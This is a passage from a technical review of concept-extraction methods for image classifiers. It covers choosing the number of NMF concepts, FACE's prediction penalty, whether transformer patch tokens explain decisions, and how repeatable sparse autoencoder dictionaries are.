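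Held-out error is more informative than training error, since a concept that fits only a few training images won't help much with new ones. But it can't determine the number of concepts on its own, because NMF with one concept per channel would also reconstruct new activations perfectly. A reasonable approach is to find the number of concepts beyond which held-out error falls only slowly, then ask whether a person could study that many.

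*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* tested 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts on 200 ImageNet classes. Reconstruction error fell with each increase, as expected, and the paper settled on 10 to balance error against computing time. The extra concepts were disproportionately ones that couldn't be predicted from the other network in the comparison.

This has at least two possible explanations. Networks might share broad concepts but differ in the details, so a small k hides real differences. Or the additional concepts might be arbitrary splits that fit the particular images, and even the same network wouldn't produce them again from different images. Held-out error and repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, a claim that two networks share most of their concepts should state k, because a larger k would probably make them look less alike.

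Bhusal and colleagues varied the number of concepts, k, from 5 to 50 for FACE and judged the results by deletion and insertion, which track the network's accuracy as important concepts are removed or added. Both scores rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, which agrees with the 25 used in CRAFT. But part of the rise in the deletion score comes from its formula. If accuracy drops from 100% to zero as soon as the most important concept is removed, the score is k / (k + 1), which is 0.83 for 5 concepts and 0.96 for 25, even though the network depends on a single concept in both cases.

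Hossain and colleagues chose k without using reconstruction error at all. Their method, G-CBM, builds a new classifier on top of a trained network. It factorises crops from all classes together, treats each concept as a node in a graph, and trains a small attention network on that graph to predict the class. For each k from 6 to 16, they calculated

Score(k) = (1/k) Σ_i D_i − λ P_k

and kept the k with the highest score. To get D_i, they take the 10% of crops in which concept i is strongest and find the share that comes from its most common class. If 90 of the top 100 crops for a concept show ambulances, D_i is 0.9. P_k is a penalty for cases where the clearly class-specific concepts (those with D_i of at least 0.6) mostly belong to the same class, and λ was 1.

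This makes sense for building a classifier, which needs concepts that separate the classes, but it is less suitable for describing what a network represents. Ambulances and recreational vehicles both have wheels, so a good "wheel" concept would have a D_i of about 0.5 and lower the score. The score also can't be used when all the images come from one class, as in ICE and CRAFT, because D_i would always be 1.

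The chosen number of concepts varied widely between networks. For one collection of skin lesions, the score was highest at 9 concepts with ResNet-50, 16 with DenseNet-201 and 6 with MobileNetV2. The networks may organise the same images differently, or the score may barely change with k, in which case the location of its maximum is mostly chance. Hossain and colleagues don't report how well the classifier performs with other values of k. On another collection, the score was highest at 10 concepts. Hossain and colleagues then set every coefficient below a threshold to zero, choosing the threshold on validation images, and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier used only 2 concepts per image on average and performed better than without the threshold. That suggests 10 concepts were more than it needed, although the test set had only about 30 images.

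### How a small error can change a prediction

Reconstruction error weights every direction in activation space equally, but the classifier is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Fel and colleagues give the example of St Bernard photographs, where a grass concept might be necessary to reconstruct the activations but irrelevant to recognising the dog. They proved that, at the layer before a linear classifier, removing concepts in order of their contributions to the class score lowers that score at least as fast as any other order. ICE calculates these same contributions, which can't be determined from the reconstruction error.

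The error that remains can matter too. Take wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1) again, and a sample with activations (1.97, 2.98, 2.06). The best reconstruction is one unit of each, (2, 3, 2). The error is 0.07 and the relative error only 0.017. Now suppose the network chooses between two classes:

| Class | Weights | Bias | Score on the activations | Score on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
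| 1 | (0, 0, 6) | 0 | 12.36 | 12.0 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 0.1 | 11.97 | 12.1 |

The network predicts class 1 from the real activations and class 2 from the reconstruction. The difference between the two classes' weights, (−3, −2, 6), has length 7 and points in the same direction as the residual, (−0.03, −0.02, 0.06), which has length 0.07. The gap between the scores therefore changes by 7 × 0.07 = 0.49, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.39.

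In general, the gap between two classes can change by at most the length of the residual times the length of the difference between their weights. The change reaches this limit only when the residual and the weight difference point along the same line, and it is zero when they are at right angles, however large the residual. The residuals that Kůr and colleagues measured were far less harmful than the one in this example.

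For a fixed network, a small enough reconstruction error can't change the predicted label unless the top two class scores were exactly tied, so Bhusal and colleagues go too far when they argue that a low error gives no control over predictions. But the relative errors for NMF in the 2023 comparison were between 0.57 and 0.75, which is too large to guarantee that the label stays the same.

### FACE: adding a penalty for changed predictions

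FACE deals with this by making the prediction part of the factorisation. Let p be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes when it runs on the real activations, and q the probabilities when it runs on UW. Bhusal and colleagues solve

minimise ½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(p‖q) subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with one term per class c. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much a changed prediction counts compared with a changed activation.

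Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't work with the extra term, so FACE uses gradient descent and sets any negative entry to zero after each step. It starts from a non-negative version of the SVD instead of random numbers. Otherwise it follows CRAFT, with averaged crops of 64 pixels and 25 concepts per class.

A low divergence limits how much the probabilities can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute changes summed over all classes are at most √(2 KL). The label can still change, as in the two-class example above, where the probability of class 1 falls from 0.60 to 0.48 with a divergence of only 0.03.

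Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ImageNet, on COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and on celebrity photographs from CelebA. The table gives the mean squared error and the divergence for ResNet-34, and lower values are better for both.

| Images | ICE: error, divergence | CRAFT: error, divergence | FACE: error, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296, 0.359 | 0.451, 0.240 | 0.497, 0.220 |
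| COCO | 0.308, 0.596 | 0.457, 0.600 | 0.462, 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.148, 0.212 | 0.498, 0.110 | 0.375, 0.021 |

FACE has the lowest divergence on all three, including with MobileNetV2. ICE has the lowest error but a higher divergence than FACE every time, so the two measures rank the methods differently. ICE factorises positions, so its errors may come from a different table, which makes them hard to compare with the others. Reconstruction can have a large effect on labels. For the COCO class "train", the network classified every test image correctly from its real activations and from FACE's reconstruction, but only 40% from CRAFT's. FACE also scored higher on deletion, with 0.891 against 0.752 for CRAFT on ImageNet with ResNet-34.

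It is much less clear that the penalty causes these improvements. Bhusal and colleagues used λ = 0.00001 for ImageNet. In a separate test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the divergence was 0.302 at that setting and at every smaller value they tried, down to 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is negligible. It rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000. A larger λ gives the divergence more weight, which can't increase the divergence at the true minimum of the objective, so the solver must have stopped somewhere else.

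The initialisation had a much bigger effect. For the class "golf", FACE had a divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39 with random initialisation, compared with 0.09 and 0.92 when initialised from the SVD. That difference in deletion score is larger than the difference between CRAFT and FACE. On CelebA, FACE reached a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT, although it also optimises a second objective. If both methods factorised the same crops, CRAFT's solver can't have found the lowest possible reconstruction error either.

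Some evidence favours the penalty. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on changes in the raw class scores, the divergence on ImageNet rose from 0.220 to 0.315, which would be unexpected if the original penalty had no effect. The cleanest test would be to run FACE's solver from the same starting point with λ set to zero, and report the divergence and deletion scores on held-out images.

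FACE needs little extra computation. With 1,500 images and an older graphics card, it took about 26 seconds per class, plus 6 seconds to prepare the activations. The main practical difficulty is choosing λ, since the best value differed by a factor of ten billion between ImageNet and CelebA, and for some classes a poor choice ruined both the accuracy and the concepts.

FACE may also give explanations that are too concentrated. Bhusal and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all concepts are equally important and approaches 1 if one concept has all the importance. They treat a high score as a sign of simplicity. With 25 concepts the maximum is 0.96, and FACE scored 0.947 or more in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. A score that high requires the top concept to have, on average, at least 84% of the total importance. The importance scores are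 Sobol indices, which exaggerate differences by squaring the contributions, but the other 24 concepts still can't add much.

Nobody has tested whether people find FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand than those from plain NMF. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on the face. They may be right, but changing the hair and the face separately in the photographs would test this more directly.

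## Whether concepts in a transformer's patch tokens explain its decisions

Factorising patch tokens gives each concept a heatmap. A strong "ear" concept over a dog's ears can only show that the ears contributed to the label "dog" if the tokens there represent what is in those patches and the network's output depends on those tokens. Both conditions roughly hold for positions in a ResNet, but a standard transformer guarantees neither, because attention can mix information from the whole image into each token and the classifier uses only the class token.

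### Tokens that store information about the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on unlabelled images. In the largest version, about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These tokens mostly lay over plain background, on patches that looked like their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Models trained on labels or captions had them at smaller sizes too.

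To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained linear models to predict various things from a single token. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own position | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
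| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

A high-norm token over empty sky can therefore reveal what type of car is elsewhere in the picture, while containing less information than usual about its own location and pixels. Darcet and colleagues think the network learns to recognise redundant squares and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If a "car" concept were strong in such a token, the concept's heatmap would mark the sky.

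These tokens could also distort the factorisation. A row that is ten times as long as the others contributes a hundred times as much to the squared size of A, so 2% of rows at that length would make up about two thirds of the total. The concept vectors would then mostly describe the stored information. Factorising the tokens after layer normalisation would reduce this imbalance but wouldn't restore the missing local information.

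To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any square and that the model discards at the end. With four registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three kinds of model they trained. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the score of an existing method for locating objects without labels then rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with a model trained on labels, but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with a model trained on captions.

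### Poor localisation without high-norm tokens

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the high-norm tokens are only a symptom. They found the patch token most similar to the class token in each image and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. For ResNets, they compared each position with the average of all positions. The table gives the percentage of images in which the best match was inside the box.

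| Training data | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| Unlabelled images (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but didn't improve the result. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm tokens and still did much worse than the ResNet.

Shi and colleagues then masked parts of the input images. When they masked the squares whose tokens were most similar to the class token, accuracy didn't fall, even with more than half of the image masked. Masking the least similar squares instead lowered accuracy by up to 60%. They call the cause "lazy aggregation". A label for the whole image doesn't require the network to keep information about the object at the object's location, and attention lets that information spread into the many background tokens. In a small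 transformer, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the share of best matches inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The masking test removes a square's pixels but keeps its token, which can collect information from the rest of the image. The network may therefore depend heavily on its background tokens while hardly needing the background pixels. A concept map over those tokens would then correctly show where the network stores its evidence, but a viewer would probably think it showed where the evidence was in the photograph.

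An earlier study, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), is more encouraging about the layers before the last. It examined the channels of the small network that processes each token after attention. In ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel squares, one channel in layer 5 responded to the gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard. Many channels in deeper layers also roughly traced objects or materials, even though attention could have mixed information from the whole picture into each token.

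In the last layer, the activations were nearly uniform across the image. Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier, without retraining it, to individual patch tokens from this layer. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. The last layer's patch tokens therefore all contain nearly the same summary of the image, so they are a poor choice for concept maps, even in a model whose patch tokens in earlier layers represent their own patches well.

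### How much the class token takes from the patch tokens

Deleting a concept from the last layer's patch tokens can't change a standard transformer's output, so a deletion test has to remove the concept at least one layer earlier, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token.

In large models, even those tokens may have little effect. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied the last attention step in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They computed the class ([CLS]) token's output twice, once with attention only to patch tokens and once with attention only to registers. In the two smaller models, the output from patch tokens closely matched the normal output. In the two larger ones, with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, it did not, and in the largest model the output from registers matched better.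 For one photograph, the largest model's output from patch tokens had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the normal output, so the two were essentially unrelated. The attention map over the patches still looked clean and plausible.

Lappe and Giese found a similar separation in large models without registers. Each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, and in the largest model the class token had nearly reached its final value one layer before the end. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that class and patch tokens separate inside a large DINOv2 model, and processes them differently within each block to improve the patch tokens. Cleaner patch tokens therefore don't necessarily influence the output more.

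These experiments cover only the end of the network. All information about the image enters through the patch tokens, so any image information in the registers and the class token must have come from patch tokens in earlier layers. A concept in the patch tokens could therefore be decisive in the middle of the network even if it is redundant by the last layer.

### The deletion test on ViT-B/16

Akash and colleagues applied their method, which derives the coefficients from a list of phrases, to the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, using 25 concepts for each of 500 ImageNet classes. They replaced the patch tokens entering the last block with their reconstruction, kept the class token from the original run, and then ran the last block and the classifier. The predicted label stayed the same for 98% of images, and the insertion score was 0.98, but the deletion score was 0.02, compared with 0.902 for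 a ResNet-34.

The patch tokens can still affect the output, because the last block's attention connects them to the class token. However, the class token has already collected information from the intact image over 11 blocks, and the last block adds its result to that information. The test therefore shows that the concepts are hardly necessary in the last block if the class token is left intact, but not whether they were necessary earlier. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that, because the class token is preserved, the deletion score can't be compared with those from convolutional networks.

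Akash and colleagues take the other two scores as evidence that the method reconstructs the patch tokens well, but the preserved class token undermines those scores too. One would expect high insertion and low deletion if the patch tokens contributed almost nothing at this point. A simple control would be to replace all the patch tokens with one average vector and count how many labels change, but they don't report one.

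The reconstruction may be poor. Their method requires both U and W to be non-negative, and they write that they ran it on patch tokens "without modification". If so, the reconstruction can't contain negative numbers, although transformer tokens contain many. They give no reconstruction error for the transformer.

The concept maps were also diffuse. A concept called "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile, although "yellow peel" did mark the banana. The maps may be diffuse because the tokens contain information from other parts of the image, or because non-negative tables were fitted to signed activations. The experiment is too limited to support Akash and colleagues' general conclusion that spatial concept methods don't readily transfer to transformers.

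They also claim, wrongly, that no earlier method of this kind was designed for both convolutional networks and transformers. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* factorised activations from both more than a year earlier, though it used the transformers' class tokens and so didn't test patch tokens.

Ghiasi and colleagues had already run almost the opposite experiment on the same architecture. They kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, so patch tokens exchanged information only with one another. They then gave the last block a class token identical for every image, so all the evidence had to come from the patch tokens in a single step. Accuracy fell only from 84.20% to 78.61%.

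The two results are compatible if the patch tokens and the class token each contain enough information to classify most images by the time they reach the last block, so that removing either one alone does little damage. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that the class token gathers its information mostly in the last layer, but their experiment shows only that it can do so.

### Whether a correct classifier must have readable patch tokens

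A popular way to interpret a patch token is to run the classifier on it as if it were the class token. If the network recognises an elephant, one might expect the tokens over the elephant to get higher "elephant" scores than the background tokens. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested this in *The Explainability Illusion*, using photographs with outlined objects. For each image, they compared the correct class's average score over the object's tokens with its average over the background tokens. They call a model aligned if the object's average is higher in at least two thirds of images, and inverted if it is higher in less than a third.

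Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were in between and four were inverted. The table gives examples, with their accuracy on the same photographs.

| Model | Object scores higher (% of images) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.7 | 91.9 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1 | 93.2 |

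The first two models have the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, but the second was trained with a method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the training loss. Its accuracy is slightly higher, but its patch scores are almost completely inverted. All 41 models trained to match images with captions were also inverted. The tokens' lengths don't explain the inversion, because the result hardly changed when Schaffer and colleagues measured only the tokens' directions.

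They then trained small transformers on artificial images of a small object in random noise. For classifiers, strong background noise tended to produce aligned models and weak noise inverted ones. In one setting for image-caption models, even three runs that differed only in the random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one in between.

Their theorem explains how this is possible without any loss of accuracy. It considers a simplified image with N positions, one of which contains an object while the others contain noise. For a given class, let e_n measure how much better the content of position n fits an object of that class than it fits the background. The best possible classifier gives the class a score of

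log(Σ_n e_n) + β

where β is a constant for the class. A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. One channel of each patch token starts with e_n, and the same channel of the class token starts at zero. Attention treats all tokens equally and adds α Σ_m e_m to this channel in every token, where α depends on the learned weights. The classifier then divides the channel by α, takes the logarithm and adds β. For the class token, α cancels. For a patch token, the score is

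log(e_n/α + Σ_m e_m) + β

Suppose there are three positions, with e = 4 for the object and e = 1 for each of the other two. Leaving out the logarithm and β, the scores are:

| α | Class token | Object's token | Each background token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 6.04 | 6.01 |

Schaffer and colleagues proved that the object's token has the higher expected score when α is above zero and the lower one when α is −1 or less. The difference approaches zero as α becomes very large in either direction. The class token's scores are the same for every α, so the training loss does not favour any one version.

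A classifier can therefore be correct without having readable patch tokens. The toy model is far simpler than a real transformer, and the theorem doesn't predict whether a particular network will be aligned. The toy model's patch tokens also come after the last attention step, so they can't affect the output. But when Schaffer and colleagues compared the last two layers of real models whose final patch tokens don't affect the output, each model was in the same category at both layers.

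The theorem is about the classifier's score for a patch token, not the token's contents. In the example, the object's token holds 4 + 6α and each background token holds 1 + 6α, so the object's is always higher by 3. A factorisation doesn't use the classifier and could, in principle, separate the object from the background for any α. If α is large, the shared 6α term would dominate the table, and a single concept could account for most of it. Subtracting each image's average token before semi-NMF would remove the shared term.

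The results rule out using ICE's formula to calculate a concept's contribution to a class score from the patch tokens of a transformer that classifies from its class token. In an inverted model such as DeiT-S/16, a concept covering the object could appear to count against the correct class.

### When patch tokens can support an explanation

There is a stronger case that concepts in patch tokens explain a model's decisions when the model averages those tokens before classifying, because deleting a concept from the last layer then changes the class score. But each token still may not describe its own patch of the image. Shi and colleagues trained versions of ViT-B/32 that combined the patch tokens in different ways, and used each token's similarity to the combined vector to locate objects in PASCAL VOC 2007. Averaging all the tokens scored 15.3, barely better than the 14.1 for attention pooling.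 When they averaged only 7 of the 49 tokens in each channel, choosing those that changed least under a smoothing filter, the score rose to 32.1 and accuracy also improved slightly.

Averaging the patch tokens therefore makes the output depend on them, but doesn't ensure that each token describes its own patch of the image. Shi and colleagues didn't factorise the tokens, and concept maps might locate objects better than similarity to one combined vector does.

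For models with a class token, it is probably best to factorise an earlier layer. Deleting a concept there can affect all the later exchanges between tokens, and the patch tokens are less likely to have become copies of one summary. The layer shouldn't be too early, because Ghiasi and colleagues found that the first layers mostly represent edges and textures, while parts and objects appear later. They also found the channels inside the feed-forward network after attention much easier to interpret than the keys, queries and values. Those channels come directly after the GELU, so they have no large negative values, which would make them more suitable for NMF than the tokens.

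To be convincing, a deletion test at such a layer must prevent the class token from preserving the original answer. One could replace it with a class token that has collected nothing from the image, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, or delete the concept from every layer up to that point. Accuracy should then collapse when all the patch tokens are replaced with an uninformative vector. If it doesn't, one can't learn much from deleting individual concepts. Both methods can disrupt the network by giving it inputs it never encountered in training, so it would also help to delete random directions of similar size for comparison.

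Even if a concept has a large effect on the output, its heatmap may not show where in the image the concept's information comes from. One could check this by masking the highlighted squares in the image and running the whole network again. If the "ear" concept stays strong after the ears are masked, its tokens must be getting their information from elsewhere in the image.

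## Repeatability, and the comparison with sparse autoencoders

Ideally, factorising the same activations twice would produce roughly the same concepts. If an "ear" concept appears in one run but not in the next, it may reflect the solver's random starting point more than the network. NMF doesn't guarantee repeatable results, because its solvers can stop at different solutions and several solutions can fit equally well. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now prefer for large vision models, are even less repeatable.

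### Matching concepts between runs

The order of the concepts is arbitrary, so the first concept of one run needn't correspond to the first concept of another. Researchers therefore scale every concept vector to length 1 and look for the one-to-one pairing that makes the pairs as similar as possible. If π(j) is the partner of concept j in the second run, and w′ marks that run's concept vectors, then

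stability = max over π of (1/k) Σ_j w_j · w′_π(j)

For vectors of length 1, the dot product w · w′ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

Suppose one run on the four-row example returns wheel (2, 0, 1) and sky (0, 3, 1), and another returns the same sky and the altered wheel that semi-NMF allows, (4, −3, 1). The two sky vectors are identical and the two wheels have a similarity of 0.79, so the stability is 0.89. The score is high despite a large change in the sky coefficients because it compares only the concept vectors.

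Vectors without negative numbers also tend to have higher similarity by chance. Two long vectors of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. If half the entries in each are set to zero at random, the similarity is still about 0.38. A stability of 0.8 is therefore less impressive for NMF than for a method with signed vectors, and it would help if papers reported the score for unrelated vectors with the same share of zeros.

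In the 2023 comparison, paired concept vectors from different runs of plain NMF were 0.14 to 0.17 apart. If that distance is one minus the cosine, their similarity was about 0.85. The runs used different images, which is a harder test than changing only the starting point.

### From tens of concepts to thousands

A sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients with a small trained network, the encoder:

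U = σ(AV + b)

Here V and b are learned, and σ sets many of the coefficients to zero. The original version uses a ReLU and a penalty on large coefficients. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each sample. Training adjusts V, b and W together by gradient descent on small batches, so the whole table never has to be in memory.

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder replaces non-negative least squares. It needs only one matrix multiplication per sample, but its answer is approximate, and the error could be large with thousands of overlapping concepts.

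Sparse autoencoders work at a much larger scale than NMF. CRAFT, which uses NMF, typically extracts 25 concepts from images of one class. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generally used five times as many concepts as channels, or 3,840 for a DINOv2 model with 768 channels. They trained for 50 passes over 250 million patch tokens from about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs.

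A sparse autoencoder can use one dictionary for every class, so a wheel can be the same concept in pictures of cars and bicycles. Separate factorisations of 1,000 classes would produce 25,000 concept vectors, without linking the wheels of one class to those of another. A large dictionary can also include concepts that few people would think to look for. Among 16,000 concepts in DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs and one that is active on barbers but not on their customers.

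NMF can cover several classes too, as in G-CBM, but its usual solvers work on the whole table at once, which is impractical for 250 million rows. For one class, however, it needs only a few hundred images and some seconds of computing, and the user has few settings to choose besides k. Someone who wants to know why a network confuses two species of bird therefore has little reason to train an autoencoder on all of ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders are also not always better at changing a model's behaviour. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) reports that, in language models, semi-NMF concepts steered the generated text towards a topic more effectively than concepts from sparse autoencoders.

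### Why retraining changed the dictionary

To measure repeatability, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same images, changing only the random seed. On DINOv2, TopK autoencoders had a stability of only about 0.5. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

They suggest that, as a first approximation, half the concepts stay the same and the other half are entirely new. An average of 0.5 would also result if every concept had a partner that was only moderately similar. The difference matters because in the first case a user could run the method twice and keep the concepts that recur.

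Their explanation for the instability starts from how gradient descent changes the concept vectors. Leaving out a constant, each step moves W in the direction

UᵀA − UᵀUW

The first term is a sum of samples weighted by their coefficients, so it pulls the concept vectors towards the data. The second term depends on the current concept vectors, which began as random numbers. If the second term dominates, the concept vectors can drift away from the data in a direction that depends on the random seed.

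This explanation is incomplete. Semi-NMF has the same reconstruction error and leaves its concept vectors just as free, so the same two terms appear. Yet when Fel and colleagues trained it by gradient descent, it was far more repeatable than sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder's encoder is a likely cause of the difference, because it also starts from random numbers and determines which samples contribute to which concept.

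### Tying concepts to the data

The proposed remedy, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This is the constraint that convex NMF uses, combined with a trained encoder. Averaging over 250 million tokens would need far too many weights, so k-means first condenses them into 32,000 cluster centres. With B for the table of centres, the dictionary is

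W = CB + Λ

where the rows of C are non-negative and sum to one. The table Λ is a small correction of limited length. It lets concept vectors move slightly outside the range of the centres, which an average could never do. Training changes C and Λ but leaves B fixed.

The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, about 90% of which are inactive for any one token. R² is the fraction by which the reconstruction reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average row. Distance from data is one minus the similarity between a concept vector and the nearest real activation, averaged over concepts.

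| Method | Stability | R² (%) | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with ReLU and penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 | 0.451 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 | 0.087 |
| Archetypal autoencoder with correction | 0.927 | 89.3 | 0.060 |

The classical factorisations are repeatable but reconstruct activations poorly, ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstruct them well but are much less repeatable, and the archetypal version does well on both. The comparison excludes plain NMF because it can't handle the negative values in DINOv2's activations. The semi-NMF and convex NMF results come from unusual versions of those methods, which use thousands of concepts, a sparsity penalty and no classical solver, so they don't show how repeatable a 25-concept factorisation of one class would be.

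Semi-NMF's concept vectors are nearly as far from the data as the ReLU autoencoder's, so staying close to the data isn't necessary for repeatability. The archetypal version's stability may also have another cause. In the published code, each concept vector starts at one of the fixed cluster centres. If the four runs shared the same centres, they all began with the same dictionary, which would raise their agreement even without the constraint. Recomputing the centres from different images for each run would be a stricter test.

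The stable dictionaries also have concept vectors concentrated in a few directions. In the three methods with a stability above 0.9, a single direction accounts for 15 to 19% of the squared size of all the concept vectors, compared with about 1% in the ordinary autoencoders. Vectors that share a direction resemble one another, so even unrelated dictionaries of this kind would get a higher stability score. Both NMF variants also contained at least two concepts with a similarity of 0.999, which are practically duplicates. Fel and colleagues regard this concentration as a sign of structure, and they may be right, but it makes the stability figures harder to compare.

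They also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. The limit stays above zero even when the two sets of activations are identical, so it doesn't rule out very different dictionaries from the same data. The evidence for repeatability therefore comes from the experiments.

Another of their tests checked whether the concepts were correct as well as repeatable. They made collages of four objects, drawn from a set of 9 to 20 such as gems, birds and playing cards, and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. For each object, they found the concept and threshold that best indicated whether it was in the picture. On DINOv2, the archetypal version was right 94 to 95% of the time, semi-NMF 83%, the TopK autoencoder 81% and convex NMF 76%.

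Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the lower scores are worse than they look, and convex NMF may have learned very little. Still, semi-NMF narrowly beat all three ordinary autoencoders on each of the four networks tested. The autoencoder's added complexity doesn't seem to help when the number of concepts is small and known. Convex NMF and the most accurate method both tie concepts to the data, so convex NMF's poor score suggests that this constraint isn't enough to find the right concepts.

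### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat all these methods as one factorisation and write that they "only differ in their constraints". Their addition to the earlier dictionary-learning view is a shape. If coefficients can't be negative, everything that a dictionary can reconstruct lies in the cone

cone(W) = { Σ_j α_j w_j : every α_j ≥ 0 }

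The cone of wheel and sky is the flat wedge between the two vectors. One method's dictionary can recover another method's concept if the concept lies inside the dictionary's cone. The dictionary with (4, −3, 1) and (0, 3, 1) can recover wheel by adding half of each vector. The dictionary with wheel and sky can't recover (4, −3, 1), because that would require subtracting sky.

Rocchi and colleagues use this to check sparse autoencoders against concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict concepts chosen by people and then derive the class from them. A good autoencoder should build each human concept from only a few of its own, because thousands of vectors with mixed signs can have a cone that fills the entire space and so contains every human concept along with every meaningless direction. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure sparsity and several kinds of alignment,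 and argue that no single measure is sufficient.

The account doesn't fit every method it covers. PCA's coefficients can be negative, so its reconstructions don't form a cone, and the paper lists ICE as a method with concept vectors at right angles, although ICE normally uses NMF. The constraints also don't determine the result, because two runs of the same autoencoder have identical constraints but produce different dictionaries, as Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework is more useful for comparing dictionaries after training than for predicting which one a user will get.

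### A comparison that k-means won

Large dictionaries can also come from clustering or classical dictionary learning. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) compared three ways of extracting concepts from a ResNet-50, so that they could trace how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in later layers. One was bisecting k-means, which starts with all the samples in one cluster and keeps splitting clusters in two. They used the cluster centres as concept vectors but let each sample combine several of them, with a penalty that kept most coefficients at zero. The other two methods were a sparse autoencoder and a classical form of dictionary learning. All three had eight concepts per channel.

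The table gives the relative error for five of the eight layers they tested, from early to late. Dictionary learning was too slow for the last two.

| Layer | Bisecting k-means | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.365 | 0.597 | 1.895 |
| 2.2 | 0.616 | 0.780 | 1.252 |
| 3.4 | 0.657 | 0.785 | 1.464 |
| 4.0 | 0.605 | – | 0.510 |
| 4.2 | 0.510 | – | 0.482 |

Bisecting k-means had the lowest error at six layers and the autoencoder at the last two. At the other six, the autoencoder's error was above 1, so setting every coefficient to zero would have given a lower error. That looks like a failure of training or scaling, so it isn't evidence that autoencoders in general can't represent those layers' activations.

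The comparison also favours k-means in two ways. First, an optimiser solved for its coefficients on each sample, while the autoencoder used its encoder. Second, the researchers collected 50,000 activation vectors per layer, one from each image. The last layers have 2,048 channels and so 16,384 concepts, which leaves about three vectors per cluster. Centres of such small clusters are bound to be close to the vectors they came from, so the errors would be more informative if the test vectors came from other images.

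Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the newest method reconstructs best. Kim and colleagues didn't include NMF, although it was a natural candidate because a ResNet-50's block outputs are non-negative. They still used sparse autoencoders to find concepts in a transformer. One of those concepts responded to three round objects, to two dogs with a person, and to the digit 3 on a ball.

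### Concepts in fragments

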